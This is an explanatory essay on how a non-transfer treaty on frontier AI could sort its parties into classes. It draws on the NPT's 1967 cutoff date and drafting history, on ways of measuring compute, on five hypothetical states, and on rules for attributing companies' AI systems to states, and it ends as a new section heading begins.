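# How a Treaty Could Define Frontier AI States

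## Why a non-transfer treaty must sort its parties

A non-transfer treaty is an agreement in which states that hold a dangerous technology promise not to pass it on, and states that lack it promise not to acquire it. The usual example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts 191 parties. An AI treaty on the same pattern would allow frontier states to hold the most advanced AI but forbid them to transfer it, while non-frontier states would promise not to receive or develop it.

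A non-transfer treaty has to sort its parties into two classes because it lets some keep what it forbids others to acquire. A treaty that banned the technology for everyone could apply the same rules to every party. So could a treaty that only restricted exports, although any party could then build the technology at home. The NPT sorts its parties in one sentence, with a cutoff date of 1 January 1967.

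### What the class decides

Article I of the NPT bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and from assisting, encouraging or inducing any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire such weapons. Article II bars all other parties, the non-nuclear-weapon states, from receiving the weapons or control over them, making them, or seeking or accepting help in making them. Other articles also treat the two groups differently.

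| | Nuclear-weapon state | Non-nuclear-weapon state |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | No article forbids it, though Article VI commits every party to negotiate towards disarmament | Article II forbids it |
| Passing the technology on | Article I forbids transfer to anyone, and help to any non-nuclear-weapon state | No general duty; Article III(2) restricts every party's exports of nuclear material and equipment |
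| Inspection | The treaty requires none | Article III requires safeguards, run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Amending the treaty | Each holds a permanent veto under Article VIII | A veto only while the state sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors |

This one-sentence definition puts each state in a class, and the class determines whether the state may own the weapon, whether it is inspected, and whether it can block a change to the rules, including a change to the definition itself.

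Sorting the parties does not settle what counts as a transfer. The United States stations nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, all non-nuclear-weapon states, and trains some of its allies' forces to use them. Many parties call this a breach of Articles I and II. The NATO states answer that moving weapons to another country is a transfer only if control of them also changes hands. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, examined the treaty's wording, negotiating record and later practice and concluded that none of them settles whether peacetime stationing is lawful, though she rejected the American argument that the treaty lapses in war. Nobody in this dispute doubts that Belgium is a non-nuclear-weapon state. An AI treaty could likewise classify its parties correctly and still face disputes over what counts as a transfer, because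 a company can run a model on servers abroad while keeping control of it.

### Two ways to sort wrongly

A definition can let in a state that does not belong in the upper class (over-inclusion), or leave out a state that does (under-inclusion).

Defining the privileged class too broadly gives privileges to states that should not have them. A state in the class may keep and improve the technology without inspection, and it gains a veto. It may also lawfully receive help from other members. Article I of the NPT bans assistance only to non-nuclear-weapon states, and Article II bans only those states from accepting it. Nuclear-weapon states may therefore help one another design and manufacture weapons, provided that they do not transfer a weapon or control of one. If an AI treaty copied this wording, a state that entered the frontier class with second-rate models could lawfully obtain from the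 leaders the techniques it lacked.

The risk grows if a treaty sorts states by what they could build rather than by what they have. In 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave President Kennedy a list of eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, retells the episode in Asterisk. China, India, Israel and South Africa built nuclear weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its six. The other four never built any. A treaty that sorted states by potential in 1963 would have allowed all eight to have nuclear weapons, and might have encouraged some of those four to build them.

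Under-inclusion is in some ways worse, because a state wrongly left out of the frontier category may have no duty against transfer at all, even if it is a party to the treaty. Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to receive or make nuclear weapons, but not to transfer them. This gap is tolerable in the nuclear case because a state that obeys Article II has no weapons to transfer, and Article III(2) covers much of the relevant equipment. A non-frontier state that obeyed an AI treaty could still have much worth transferring, such as chips, training methods, or a model just below the frontier threshold.

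It can also happen outside the treaty, when a capable state does not join because it finds the lower class unacceptable. Pakistan never joined the NPT, so Article I never bound it. A.Q. Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's weapons programme, ran an illicit nuclear network that Robichaud counts among the hardest tests of the controls that developed around the treaty.

Reducing one error increases the other. A demanding definition keeps the privileged class small but leaves out more of the capable states, and a generous one does the reverse. Drafters can make under-inclusion less harmful by applying the non-transfer obligation to every party, so that a capable party in the lower class could no longer export lawfully. An illustrative clause, taken from no published draft, might read: "No Party shall transfer a controlled AI model to any recipient, or assist any non-frontier State to develop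 one." The clause would not bind a state that refused to sign.

### Frontier AI, and how to count the computing behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term is relative, which is awkward for a treaty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, has used a working definition under which a language model is frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when its developer published it. A model that meets this definition keeps the label, but a model of the same size published two years later might well not qualify.

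Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and correcting the numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, much of which can run in parallel, so developers use specialised chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of these chips. People who think about AI treaties keep coming back to hardware mainly because chips are physical objects that draw power and sit in large buildings, whereas the finished weights are a computer file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Robichaud looked for AI's counterpart to enriched uranium and settled on computing resources, but added that an observer who can find a server cluster will struggle to tell what it is being used for.

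Two units matter, and they measure different things. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. An H100-equivalent (H100e) measures a stock of chips, taking one Nvidia H100 as the yardstick. The two connect through time:

training FLOP = number of chips × rated speed of each × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running

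AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the H100 a rated performance of about 15,800 on the scale used in US export rules, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, that is roughly 990 trillion operations per second. If a developer ran 100,000 of these chips for 90 days at an assumed 40 per cent of the rated speed, the run would use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Half as many chips running for twice as long would give the same total, so a limit on the number of chips does not by itself limit the size of a run.

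The largest training run on Epoch AI's public list is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Larger runs may well exist. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that developers often do not disclose the exact figure. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI has had to infer a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores.

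To add up different types of chips, analysts convert each type into H100 equivalents (H100e), using the ratio of its performance to an H100's. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* converts 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in early 2022 into 46,554 H100e, or about 0.32 each. Newer chips can count for more than one H100e. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a quarter in 2026 in which Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google, worth 2 million H100e, or about 2.5 each. Counting chips without converting them would therefore badly mislead a treaty body. But the conversion is based on arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal for running a trained model. On Epoch AI's figures, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

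In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100e. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI could trace. The owners and users of compute are often different firms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of it rented. A large stock of compute also does not imply large training runs, since about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers.

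### No such treaty exists yet

No AI treaty with two classes of state is in force. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first binding international AI treaty. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not rank its parties by what AI they have. It has not taken effect, because it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to Kris Yotam's wiki's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union.

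The United States and China, which any frontier class would have to include, are talking about AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported in September that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In mid-November, with the next round due, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel. A week later, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss developers' duties before they release a system. None of this is a negotiation over classes of state. Outside government, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a draft agreement describes one set of training limits for every signatory, though it gives American and Chinese inspectors a special approval role.

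### Five states and four questions

It helps to test each definition on imaginary countries, because using real ones would bring in their disputes. Five imaginary countries are enough to show most of the difficulties.

- State A leads in both models and compute. Its companies own most of the world's AI chips, and some of those chips are abroad.
- State B is some months behind A and makes its own chips. Its closest real counterpart is China, where Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre running on Huawei's chips, with about 81,000 H100e. On the assumptions of the sum above, that one site would need about six months to match Grok 4's training run.
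- State C hosts very large data centres that belong to A's companies, and has no leading developer of its own. Counted by territory it is a giant, and counted by ownership it has almost nothing. A's models on C's soil are in much the same position as American bombs in Belgium.
- State D has one very capable developer and few chips. The developer rents computing power abroad, and it uses distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Renting does not mark D's developer as an also-ran, since OpenAI and Anthropic do it too.
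- State E has little of anything when it signs, but grows fast. OpenAI's own compute rose about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025. If E kept up that pace from one-seventeenth of a fixed threshold, it would reach the threshold two years after signing.

Any sensible definition would put A in the frontier class. B probably belongs there too, if only because it is unlikely to sign as anything less. C and D are harder to classify. A test that counts only the chips within a state's territory might make both sorting errors by admitting C and excluding D.

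A treaty must also settle who applies the definition. It can name its frontier states, let each party declare its own class, or give the decision to a council or technical agency. The choice matters most in doubtful cases, and states that already hold the privilege have an interest in how those cases are decided.

A party's classification is of little use if the other parties cannot check it. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. A threshold of 1.5 million would fall inside the ranges for four of the five American developers in that dataset, even though these companies publish accounts and are studied by many analysts. A government with reasons to hide its capacity would be harder to classify.

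The last question is how to treat a crossing state, which is one that first meets the factual test for frontier status after the treaty is signed. E may cross by breaking its promise not to develop frontier AI, or it may cross without breaking any promise, if the test counts chips and E has bought them for hospitals and banks. The treaty could promote E to frontier status, order it to stop, or keep calling it a non-frontier state whatever it has built. Promotion would give other states a reason to follow E, while keeping the label unchanged might leave a capable state with no duty against transfer.

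## The NPT's 1967 test date and the states it left out

The second sentence of Article IX(3) of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "has manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. A state that first does so after that date keeps its existing classification. India first exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and North Korea in 2006, so neither can be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

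### What the sentence requires

As Shaker explained in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), a state must have manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China.

The word "manufactured" excludes a state that merely holds another country's bombs, but it is otherwise vague. Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden in the negotiations, compared manufacture to a long ladder and asked at which rung the treaty should block the climb. The United States declined to give a full definition. William Foster, who led the American delegation, told Congress that building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would making parts useful only in a nuclear explosive, but enriching uranium under inspection would not. The vagueness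 causes difficulty in Article II, which forbids manufacture. It hardly matters in the definition of a nuclear-weapon state, because a state that has exploded its own bomb has plainly manufactured one.

A nuclear explosion happens on a particular day, and other governments can usually detect it. In April 1967 D.G. Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, discussed a different criterion, the national decision to make or otherwise possess a nuclear explosive. This is arguably closer to what matters, since an untested bomb may well work, but a government can keep a decision secret for years. The explosion criterion is much easier to apply, but it leaves out any state that acquires nuclear weapons without testing one.

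The treaty does not define a nuclear weapon. American officials told Congress that the term meant bombs and warheads, not the missiles and aircraft that deliver them, and the Soviet side raised no objection. The words "other nuclear explosive device" cover devices for digging canals or building dams, projects that some governments seriously considered in the 1960s. Nobody could tell such a device from a bomb, so the sponsors put both under the same rule. Brazil and India refused to give up the right to peaceful explosions. Brazil proposed amendments, including changes to the definition of a nuclear-weapon state, but the United States and the Soviet Union rejected them.

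Shaker pointed out that a state that had secretly tested a nuclear device before 1967 could reveal the test later and claim nuclear-weapon-state status. No state has tried this, and a test in the 1960s would have been hard to conceal for long. An AI treaty with a past cutoff date would be more exposed to such claims, because a developer can train a model without outsiders noticing.

### From control of weapons to a test explosion

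The negotiators started with a different definition of a nuclear state. They worked mostly in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. The United States submitted its first draft there on 17 August 1965, with support from Canada, Italy and the United Kingdom (United Nations, 1965). The texts that Shaker reprints show that the definition changed almost completely over the next two years.

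| Text | What put a state in the nuclear class | Cutoff date |
|---|---|---|
| American draft, 17 August 1965 | "Independent power to use nuclear weapons" | Left blank |
| Soviet draft, 24 September 1965 | "Possessing" nuclear weapons, with no definition | None |
| American amendments, March 1966 | "Controlling" nuclear weapons, meaning the right or ability to fire them without the agreement of an existing nuclear-weapon state | Left blank |
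| Joint text, 24 August 1967 | Having manufactured and exploded a device | 1 January 1967 |

The American versions defined a nuclear-weapon state by its control over firing the weapons, because of a dispute about NATO. The United States wanted to leave room for a multilateral force, in which allied countries would jointly own and crew nuclear-armed ships. The Soviet Union thought this would give West Germany access to the bomb. The State Department's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), an official history, records that President Johnson decided in April 1964 to keep working for the force. If control was the test, West Germany could have joined the force and still counted as non-nuclear, as long as the United States kept a veto over firing. The 1966 wording was also slightly circular, since it defined a nuclear-weapon state by control, and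 control by reference to existing nuclear-weapon states.

The British delegate raised two objections to the word "possessing" in the Soviet draft. First, because the draft had no base date, a state could delay ratifying until it had built its own weapons, then join as a nuclear power. Second, a state that only had custody of another state's weapons might count as possessing them.

The joint text of August 1967 met both objections. It fixed a date and based the definition on manufacture and testing, so custody of weapons alone did not qualify a state. The State Department's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), a note for American embassies to hand to foreign governments, explained that the definition was meant to prevent an increase in the number of nuclear-weapon states. Timerbaev (1999), a former diplomat who took part in arms control talks, gives the Soviet account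 in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*. He writes that the definition was meant to prevent a state from gaining nuclear-weapon status by building weapons long after the treaty took effect.

The State Department's note explains less about why a test explosion replaced control. By 1967 the proposal for a multilateral force had faded, so the sponsors probably had little reason to keep a definition built around it. Control would also have been awkward to verify, whereas an explosion could be verified without knowing anyone's chain of command. American officials conceded that they could not ask Moscow to endorse Washington's secret nuclear arrangements with its allies.

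The cutoff date was nearly eight months in the past when the sponsors proposed it, so no government could read the draft and hurry to qualify. The State Department justified the date by citing General Assembly Resolution 2149, which in late 1966 had appealed to all states to do nothing that might spread nuclear weapons while negotiations went on. The resolution gave the date some basis, but it was only an appeal, and it did not warn states that their future legal class would depend on what they had done by the end of that year.

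Because the test date had already passed, the definition was also equivalent to a list of five states. Two of them, France and China, had no part in writing it. France left its seat on the Geneva committee empty, and China was not a member. In May 1964, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had advised against making Chinese membership a condition of any agreement, because China would almost certainly refuse and prevent a treaty. China tested its first bomb that October. The definition made both countries nuclear-weapon states without their consent and without binding them to anything. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies dates China's accession to March 1992 and France's to August of that year, so for 22 years after the treaty took effect, Article I applied to only three of the five states it was written for. France announced in 1968 that it would behave as if it had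 signed. China made no such promise at the time, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told his colleagues in 1969 that China's position on non-proliferation was contrary to the Soviet Union's.

The same could happen with State B under an AI treaty. B could be in the frontier class by the treaty's definition on the day it opens for signature, but B would have no treaty obligations until it joined.

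### Why nobody can enter the class, or leave it

In February 1966 Myrdal counted four groups of countries: the nuclear superpowers, other powers with some nuclear weapons, states with the potential to build them, and states that were definitely non-nuclear. She wondered whether one treaty could cover such different situations. The sponsors settled on two groups, and the treaty has no third category for a state that acquires nuclear weapons later.

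According to Shaker, a state that first tests a nuclear weapon after the treaty's 1967 date has broken Article II if it is already a party. If it is not a party, it may apply to join, though the American, British and Soviet governments, which receive accession documents, might refuse to accept them. If they accept, the state would join as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promise not to manufacture nuclear weapons. It would then have to stop making them or persuade the other parties to amend the treaty. Adrian Fisher, the deputy director of the US arms control agency, confirmed to the Senate that the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state would exclude any nation that acquired a nuclear capability after the date.

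The NPT can be amended, but its parties have never done so. Any party may propose an amendment under Article VIII, and a third of the parties, or 64 of 191, can require a conference to consider it. Adoption takes a majority of all parties, or 96 votes, and any nuclear-weapon state or member of the IAEA's board can veto it. China alone could therefore block a proposal to admit India, as could any one of several dozen board members.

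Ratification raises a further difficulty, because the drafters do not seem to have had the definition in mind when they wrote the rule for amendments. Under the August 1967 draft, an amendment would have bound every party once enough of them had ratified it. Romania objected, and in the final text an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. Timerbaev noted that different governments could then be bound by different versions of the treaty. This would be a nuisance for most clauses, but an amendment to Article IX(3) that recognized India would make it a nuclear-weapon state in its dealings with some parties and a non-nuclear-weapon state in its dealings with others. The same shipment of bomb components from France to India might then be lawful under one version and a breach under the other.

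A state cannot leave the class either, because the test is what it "has" done, and no later act can undo an explosion. If the United Kingdom dismantled its last warhead, it would still be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Article II would not bar it from building more, and it would keep its veto over amendments. An AI treaty that copied the wording would keep State A in the frontier class even if its companies fell far behind, while State E could never enter.

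### Who inherits the status

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 and left nuclear weapons in four successor states: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The definition has no rule for the breakup of a nuclear-weapon state. Read literally, it covers only states that manufactured and exploded a device before 1967, and none of the four was an independent country then. Kazakhstan could point out, though, that the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, took place on Kazakh soil.

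Diplomacy settled which of the Soviet Union's successors would count as a nuclear-weapon state. Russia took over the Soviet membership, and the James Martin Center's list of parties shows it as a nuclear-weapon state with the Soviet ratification date of 5 March 1970. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised in the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992 to join as non-nuclear-weapon states. Belarus joined in July 1993, Kazakhstan in February 1994 and Ukraine in December 1994, and their last warheads had gone to Russia by the end of 1996.

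The abandoned drafts would have handled the interval differently. Ukraine had thousands of warheads on its territory but could not launch them without Russia's agreement, so it would have counted as non-nuclear under the American wording of 1966. Under the Soviet word "possessing," it could at least have argued that it was a nuclear power, which is the problem with custody that the British delegate had foreseen.

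Moscow had already faced a version of the problem in 1968. Soviet Ukraine and Soviet Byelorussia had their own seats at the United Nations and could have signed the treaty, but neither did. According to Timerbaev, the Soviet leadership decided that the two republics could feasibly join only as nuclear powers, which would have increased the number of such powers. Joining as non-nuclear states would have put all their nuclear activity under international inspection.

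The United States told its allies that a new federal European state could inherit nuclear status from a member such as France or Britain if the federation took over all external security functions, including defence. The Soviet Union did not challenge this reading. Italy and West Germany signed the treaty on the stated understanding that it would not obstruct European unification. Under the American interpretation, the number of nuclear-weapon states cannot grow, but their population and territory can. This matters for AI because countries can pool chips and laboratories far more easily than they can merge their governments, and the rule about external security would give no guidance on a joint venture.

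### The states the date left out

India opposed the treaty while it was still being drafted, and announced in 1968 that it would not sign. On 18 May 1974 it exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. Calling the device peaceful did not change India's legal position, because the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state treats all nuclear explosives alike and the cutoff date had passed seven years earlier. India tested again in May 1998, this time openly as part of a weapons programme, and Pakistan tested later that month.

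The UN Security Council responded on 6 June 1998 with Resolution 1172. The council condemned the tests, demanded that both countries stop testing, and urged them to join the NPT without delay and without conditions. It also noted that under the treaty neither India nor Pakistan could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state, which only the council's five permanent members hold. India and Pakistan could therefore join only by giving up their nuclear weapons, and both declined.

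Ten years later the Nuclear Suppliers Group partly undid the exclusion. The group consists of exporting countries and began meeting in London in 1975, the year after India's first test. By the 2000s its guidelines generally forbade nuclear sales to any country outside the recognised five unless the buyer put all its nuclear activities under IAEA inspection. In September 2008 the group exempted India, allowing members to sell it reactors and fuel for civilian plants under inspection while its military plants stayed closed to inspectors. India promised to continue its voluntary halt to testing, to follow the group's export guidelines, and not to transfer enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it.

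India thereby gained something close to a nuclear-weapon state's position in the civilian market, without a change to Article IX(3) or a veto over amendments. It also accepted part of a non-transfer obligation that it had never had under the treaty. These political commitments were weaker than a treaty duty, but the bargain is probably the best evidence that a treaty body can obtain restraint from a crossing state without changing its treaty status, if the body has something else to offer. The bargain also damaged the treaty's credibility, because countries that had given up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian technology saw a country that had built them receive similar access. The group gave Pakistan no such exemption.

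Israel has never joined the treaty. Most analysts believe that it has nuclear weapons, but its government neither confirms nor denies this and has never declared a test. No cutoff date would have made Israel a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, because the definition requires a state to have exploded a nuclear device, and on the public record Israel has not.

South Africa is the only country that built nuclear weapons and later joined the NPT. It made its devices in the 1970s and 1980s, never tested any, dismantled them, and acceded on 10 July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. IAEA inspectors then examined its nuclear material and the history of its programme. South Africa did not need to be reclassified because it had never met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. It followed the route Shaker had described a decade earlier for a state that developed nuclear weapons after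 the treaty's 1967 cutoff and wanted to join.

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003, and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but it needs no one's approval. The 1967 test date had little to do with North Korea's choice. Even so, the case shows a limit of any closed class, since a party that wants the weapon but cannot join the class can still leave the treaty.

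### Did the date work?

The date achieved its narrow aim. The treaty still recognises the same five nuclear-weapon states as in 1968, although four more countries have nuclear weapons or almost certainly do. Building these weapons did not give any of the four a veto or a lawful claim to weapons under the treaty.

The 1967 date also closed a loophole that had worried the British delegate. Several industrial countries that could probably have built a bomb took years to ratify the treaty. West Germany and Italy ratified in May 1975, Japan in June 1976 and Switzerland in March 1977. Without a cutoff date, each could have used those years to build and explode a device, then joined as a nuclear-weapon state. The fixed date removed that incentive, but nobody can measure how strong it was, and other things may have held these countries back. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and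 the Soviet Union regarded West German membership as one of the main purposes of the treaty.

In 1980, Shaker listed six countries close to the bomb that had not joined and that nobody expected to join: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling its weapons. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and neither had built any. India, Israel and Pakistan remain outside, and all three have kept nuclear weapons. Six cases are not many, but in these the fixed date did not stop countries from changing their minds if they were willing to be unarmed when they joined, while it offered nothing to countries that meant to stay armed.

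Those three therefore have no duty under Article I, and A.Q. Khan's network showed in Pakistan's case that the omission can matter. A treaty with a later date, or with none, could have admitted Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state after 1998 and bound it not to transfer. But the same rule would have offered every other party that status as a reward for a successful test. The drafters preferred to leave a few states without transfer duties rather than offer that reward to all. The choice seems defensible for nuclear weapons, because building a bomb takes years and has remained rare. It would seem less defensible for a technology that many countries were likely to acquire at about the same time, because the treaty would then leave many states without transfer duties.

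### India's charge of discrimination

India stayed out of the NPT because it objected to a treaty that forbade some states to make nuclear weapons but allowed others to go on making them. The choice of date was not the reason, since India had no bomb in 1967 and did not ask to be counted among the states that did.

V.C. Trivedi, India's delegate in Geneva, called the spread of weapons to new countries horizontal proliferation and the growth of existing arsenals vertical proliferation. He argued that the arsenals caused the spread, so a treaty against the spread alone would leave its cause in place. He could rely on Resolution 2028 of November 1965, in which the General Assembly had asked for a treaty without loopholes that might let "nuclear or non-nuclear Powers" proliferate, and for an acceptable balance of obligations between them. India suggested that the first article should stop all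 states from producing nuclear weapons, with separate articles to follow on transfer and on reducing stockpiles. It also objected to letting nuclear-weapon states help one another.

The United States and the Soviet Union replied that their draft followed a 1961 General Assembly resolution, proposed by Ireland, which had asked only the states without nuclear weapons to promise not to make them. They also argued that disarmament would take long negotiations, during which more countries might acquire the bomb. Stopping the spread first, they said, would make everyone safer in the meantime, especially non-nuclear countries, and would improve the conditions for disarmament later. Shaker observed that both governments disputed the timing and did not really dispute the idea of vertical proliferation.

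This reply is reasonable if the later negotiations succeed, but the treaty did little to ensure that they would. Article VI commits the parties to negotiate in good faith but sets no timetable. Romania proposed that the nuclear powers accept concrete measures within five years, and the Soviet Union rejected this in March 1968, saying it would wreck cooperation on the treaty. Thirty years after the signing, Timerbaev wrote that the United States and Russia had made slow progress and that Britain, France and China had not yet begun to negotiate. India's prediction has therefore proved more accurate than the sponsors' assurances.

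India's record is less consistent than its argument. It insisted throughout on keeping the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, which everyone agreed were technically the same as weapons tests, and it carried one out in 1974. But its conduct does not answer the charge that the treaty divides states into an upper and a lower class. A better cutoff date will not satisfy a state that resents being in the lower class. The treaty has to offer such a state either limits on the upper class or some compensation outside the definition, such as the nuclear suppliers eventually gave India.

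### Help from a state that has no bomb

Article II restricts what non-nuclear-weapon states can receive, including help with making nuclear weapons, but not what they can give. If one non-nuclear-weapon party helps another make them, the recipient breaks the treaty, but if the recipient is not a party, neither country breaks Articles I and II as written. For example, West Germany could have helped Pakistan make nuclear weapons without breaking either article.

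The American drafts of 1965 and 1966 barred non-nuclear states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, and the Soviet draft forbade every party to encourage or support a state that was seeking them. The joint text of August 1967 dropped the prohibition on non-nuclear states. On 26 September 1967, Egypt, then officially the United Arab Republic, proposed adding to Article II a promise by non-nuclear parties not to assist, encourage or induce any other non-nuclear state to acquire the weapons.

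Canada's delegate considered the loophole theoretical. Egypt's delegate replied that it could become practical at another time or place, and that if it was only theoretical, closing it would do no harm. The two sponsors still refused the amendment. They gave assurances that they would treat such help as a violation, because it would raise the presumption that the state providing it wanted nuclear weapons for itself. They also pointed to the export rule in Article III(2), which makes inspection a condition of supply.

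Neither argument is very strong. Mason Willrich, an American lawyer who wrote on the treaty, observed that Article III(2) covers supplies "for peaceful purposes", so a party that openly sent uranium for a weapons programme would seem to fall outside it. Elizabeth Young, a British writer on arms control, thought the presumption naive, because a government that had decided to build a bomb might well hire foreign help first and withdraw from the treaty at the last moment. She also recalled an American concession that the treaty permitted whatever it did not specifically prohibit.

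The sponsors may also have worried that if they reopened the article, other countries might press them to forbid non-nuclear states to help the nuclear powers too, for instance by selling them uranium for warheads. Shaker, himself an Egyptian diplomat, concluded that the loophole was real and dangerous, and recommended an amendment to close it. He also reported that nobody had complained of its use by August 1979. The treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America forbids its members to take part in anyone's weapons programme, so the missing duty could have been drafted.

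Egypt's second proposal would have required each nuclear-weapon state to ensure that no person or company under its jurisdiction took part in anything that Article I forbids. The sponsors refused this change too. Nigeria suggested a similar duty for all parties. The Egyptian delegate argued that the good faith of governments was not enough, because private firms played a large part in the arms business and national laws on them differed. The Soviet delegate replied that the existing articles were broad enough to cover private recipients. The American delegate argued that his country's law kept work on nuclear weapons under government control, so the promises that counted were those of governments.

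Shaker accepted that a state would be responsible under general international law if people within its jurisdiction broke the treaty. Georges Fischer, a French legal scholar, thought the sponsors should have adopted both proposals, because private companies were becoming more important in the nuclear industry. Pakistan's programme supports his view. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor in the enrichment industry, and Pakistan bought much of its equipment from European firms. The American answer would be even weaker for AI, because companies own the most capable models.

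## When a company's AI counts as its state's

Companies own the leading AI models and most AI chips, so a treaty that sorts states by their AI needs an attribution rule to decide when a company's models or chips count as a state's. The NPT did not need one because governments had carried out every explosion that mattered. An AI treaty needs one whichever test it uses, because a company will usually have trained the model before the cutoff date, installed the chips, or built the system that passes the capability test.

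General international law treats a private company's conduct as the state's own only in special cases, such as when the company acts on the government's instructions. Under this rule, hardly any frontier models would count as trained by the United States. A government may still be responsible for failing to stop something it had a duty to prevent.

### What "jurisdiction or control" means

Arms treaties usually cover private activity through the phrase "jurisdiction or control". The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not yet entered into force, commits each party to prevent nuclear explosions "at any place under its jurisdiction or control". Article III of the NPT applies inspections to peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere.

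Jurisdiction is legal authority, which a state has over its territory, over ships and aircraft on its register, and to a lesser extent over its citizens and companies abroad. Control is actual power, with or without legal title, as when an army occupies part of another country. Either is enough to make a state responsible, so two states can be responsible for the same place. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, if one party keeps chemical weapons at a base it controls in another party's territory, the owner must declare them and the host must report them too.

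Overlap causes trouble in a definition, because if the chips in one building count for two states, both might qualify as frontier states based on the same hardware. It does little harm when the treaty creates a duty to prevent something, since two governments watching a site are better than none.

The phrase also suits buildings better than companies. A separate clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad, but that clause covers only individuals. The Convention leaves oversight of a company's foreign subsidiary mainly to the country where the subsidiary operates. An AI treaty with the same wording would leave most of the oversight of State A's overseas data centres to State C.

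### Five ways to attribute a system

Drafters who want a sharper rule have at least five to choose from.

- Location counts chips, and any model running on them, for the state where the data centre stands. Inspectors can check this more easily than anything else on the list, but a state could enter the frontier class by granting planning permission.
- Incorporation counts a model for the state where its developer has its legal registration. The International Court of Justice took roughly this approach to a company's nationality in its *Barcelona Traction* judgment of 1970. Registration is public, but it can have little to do with where the work happens. Alibaba's parent company has its registration in the Cayman Islands, a British territory, so a careless clause could put a Chinese developer's models on Britain's account.
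- Ownership follows the shares up to the ultimate parent company and counts the asset for the state where that parent has its headquarters. Subsidiaries cannot easily defeat this rule. It has to be applied to the chips and the developer separately, though, because they often have different owners.
- Custody counts a model for the state where its weights are kept. This follows the thing that a non-transfer treaty most needs to keep from spreading, but a file can be in several countries at once.
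- Operational control counts a system for the state whose people can switch it on or off. It is probably closest to what would matter in a crisis, and it is the hardest to verify from outside.

### One data centre under all five rules

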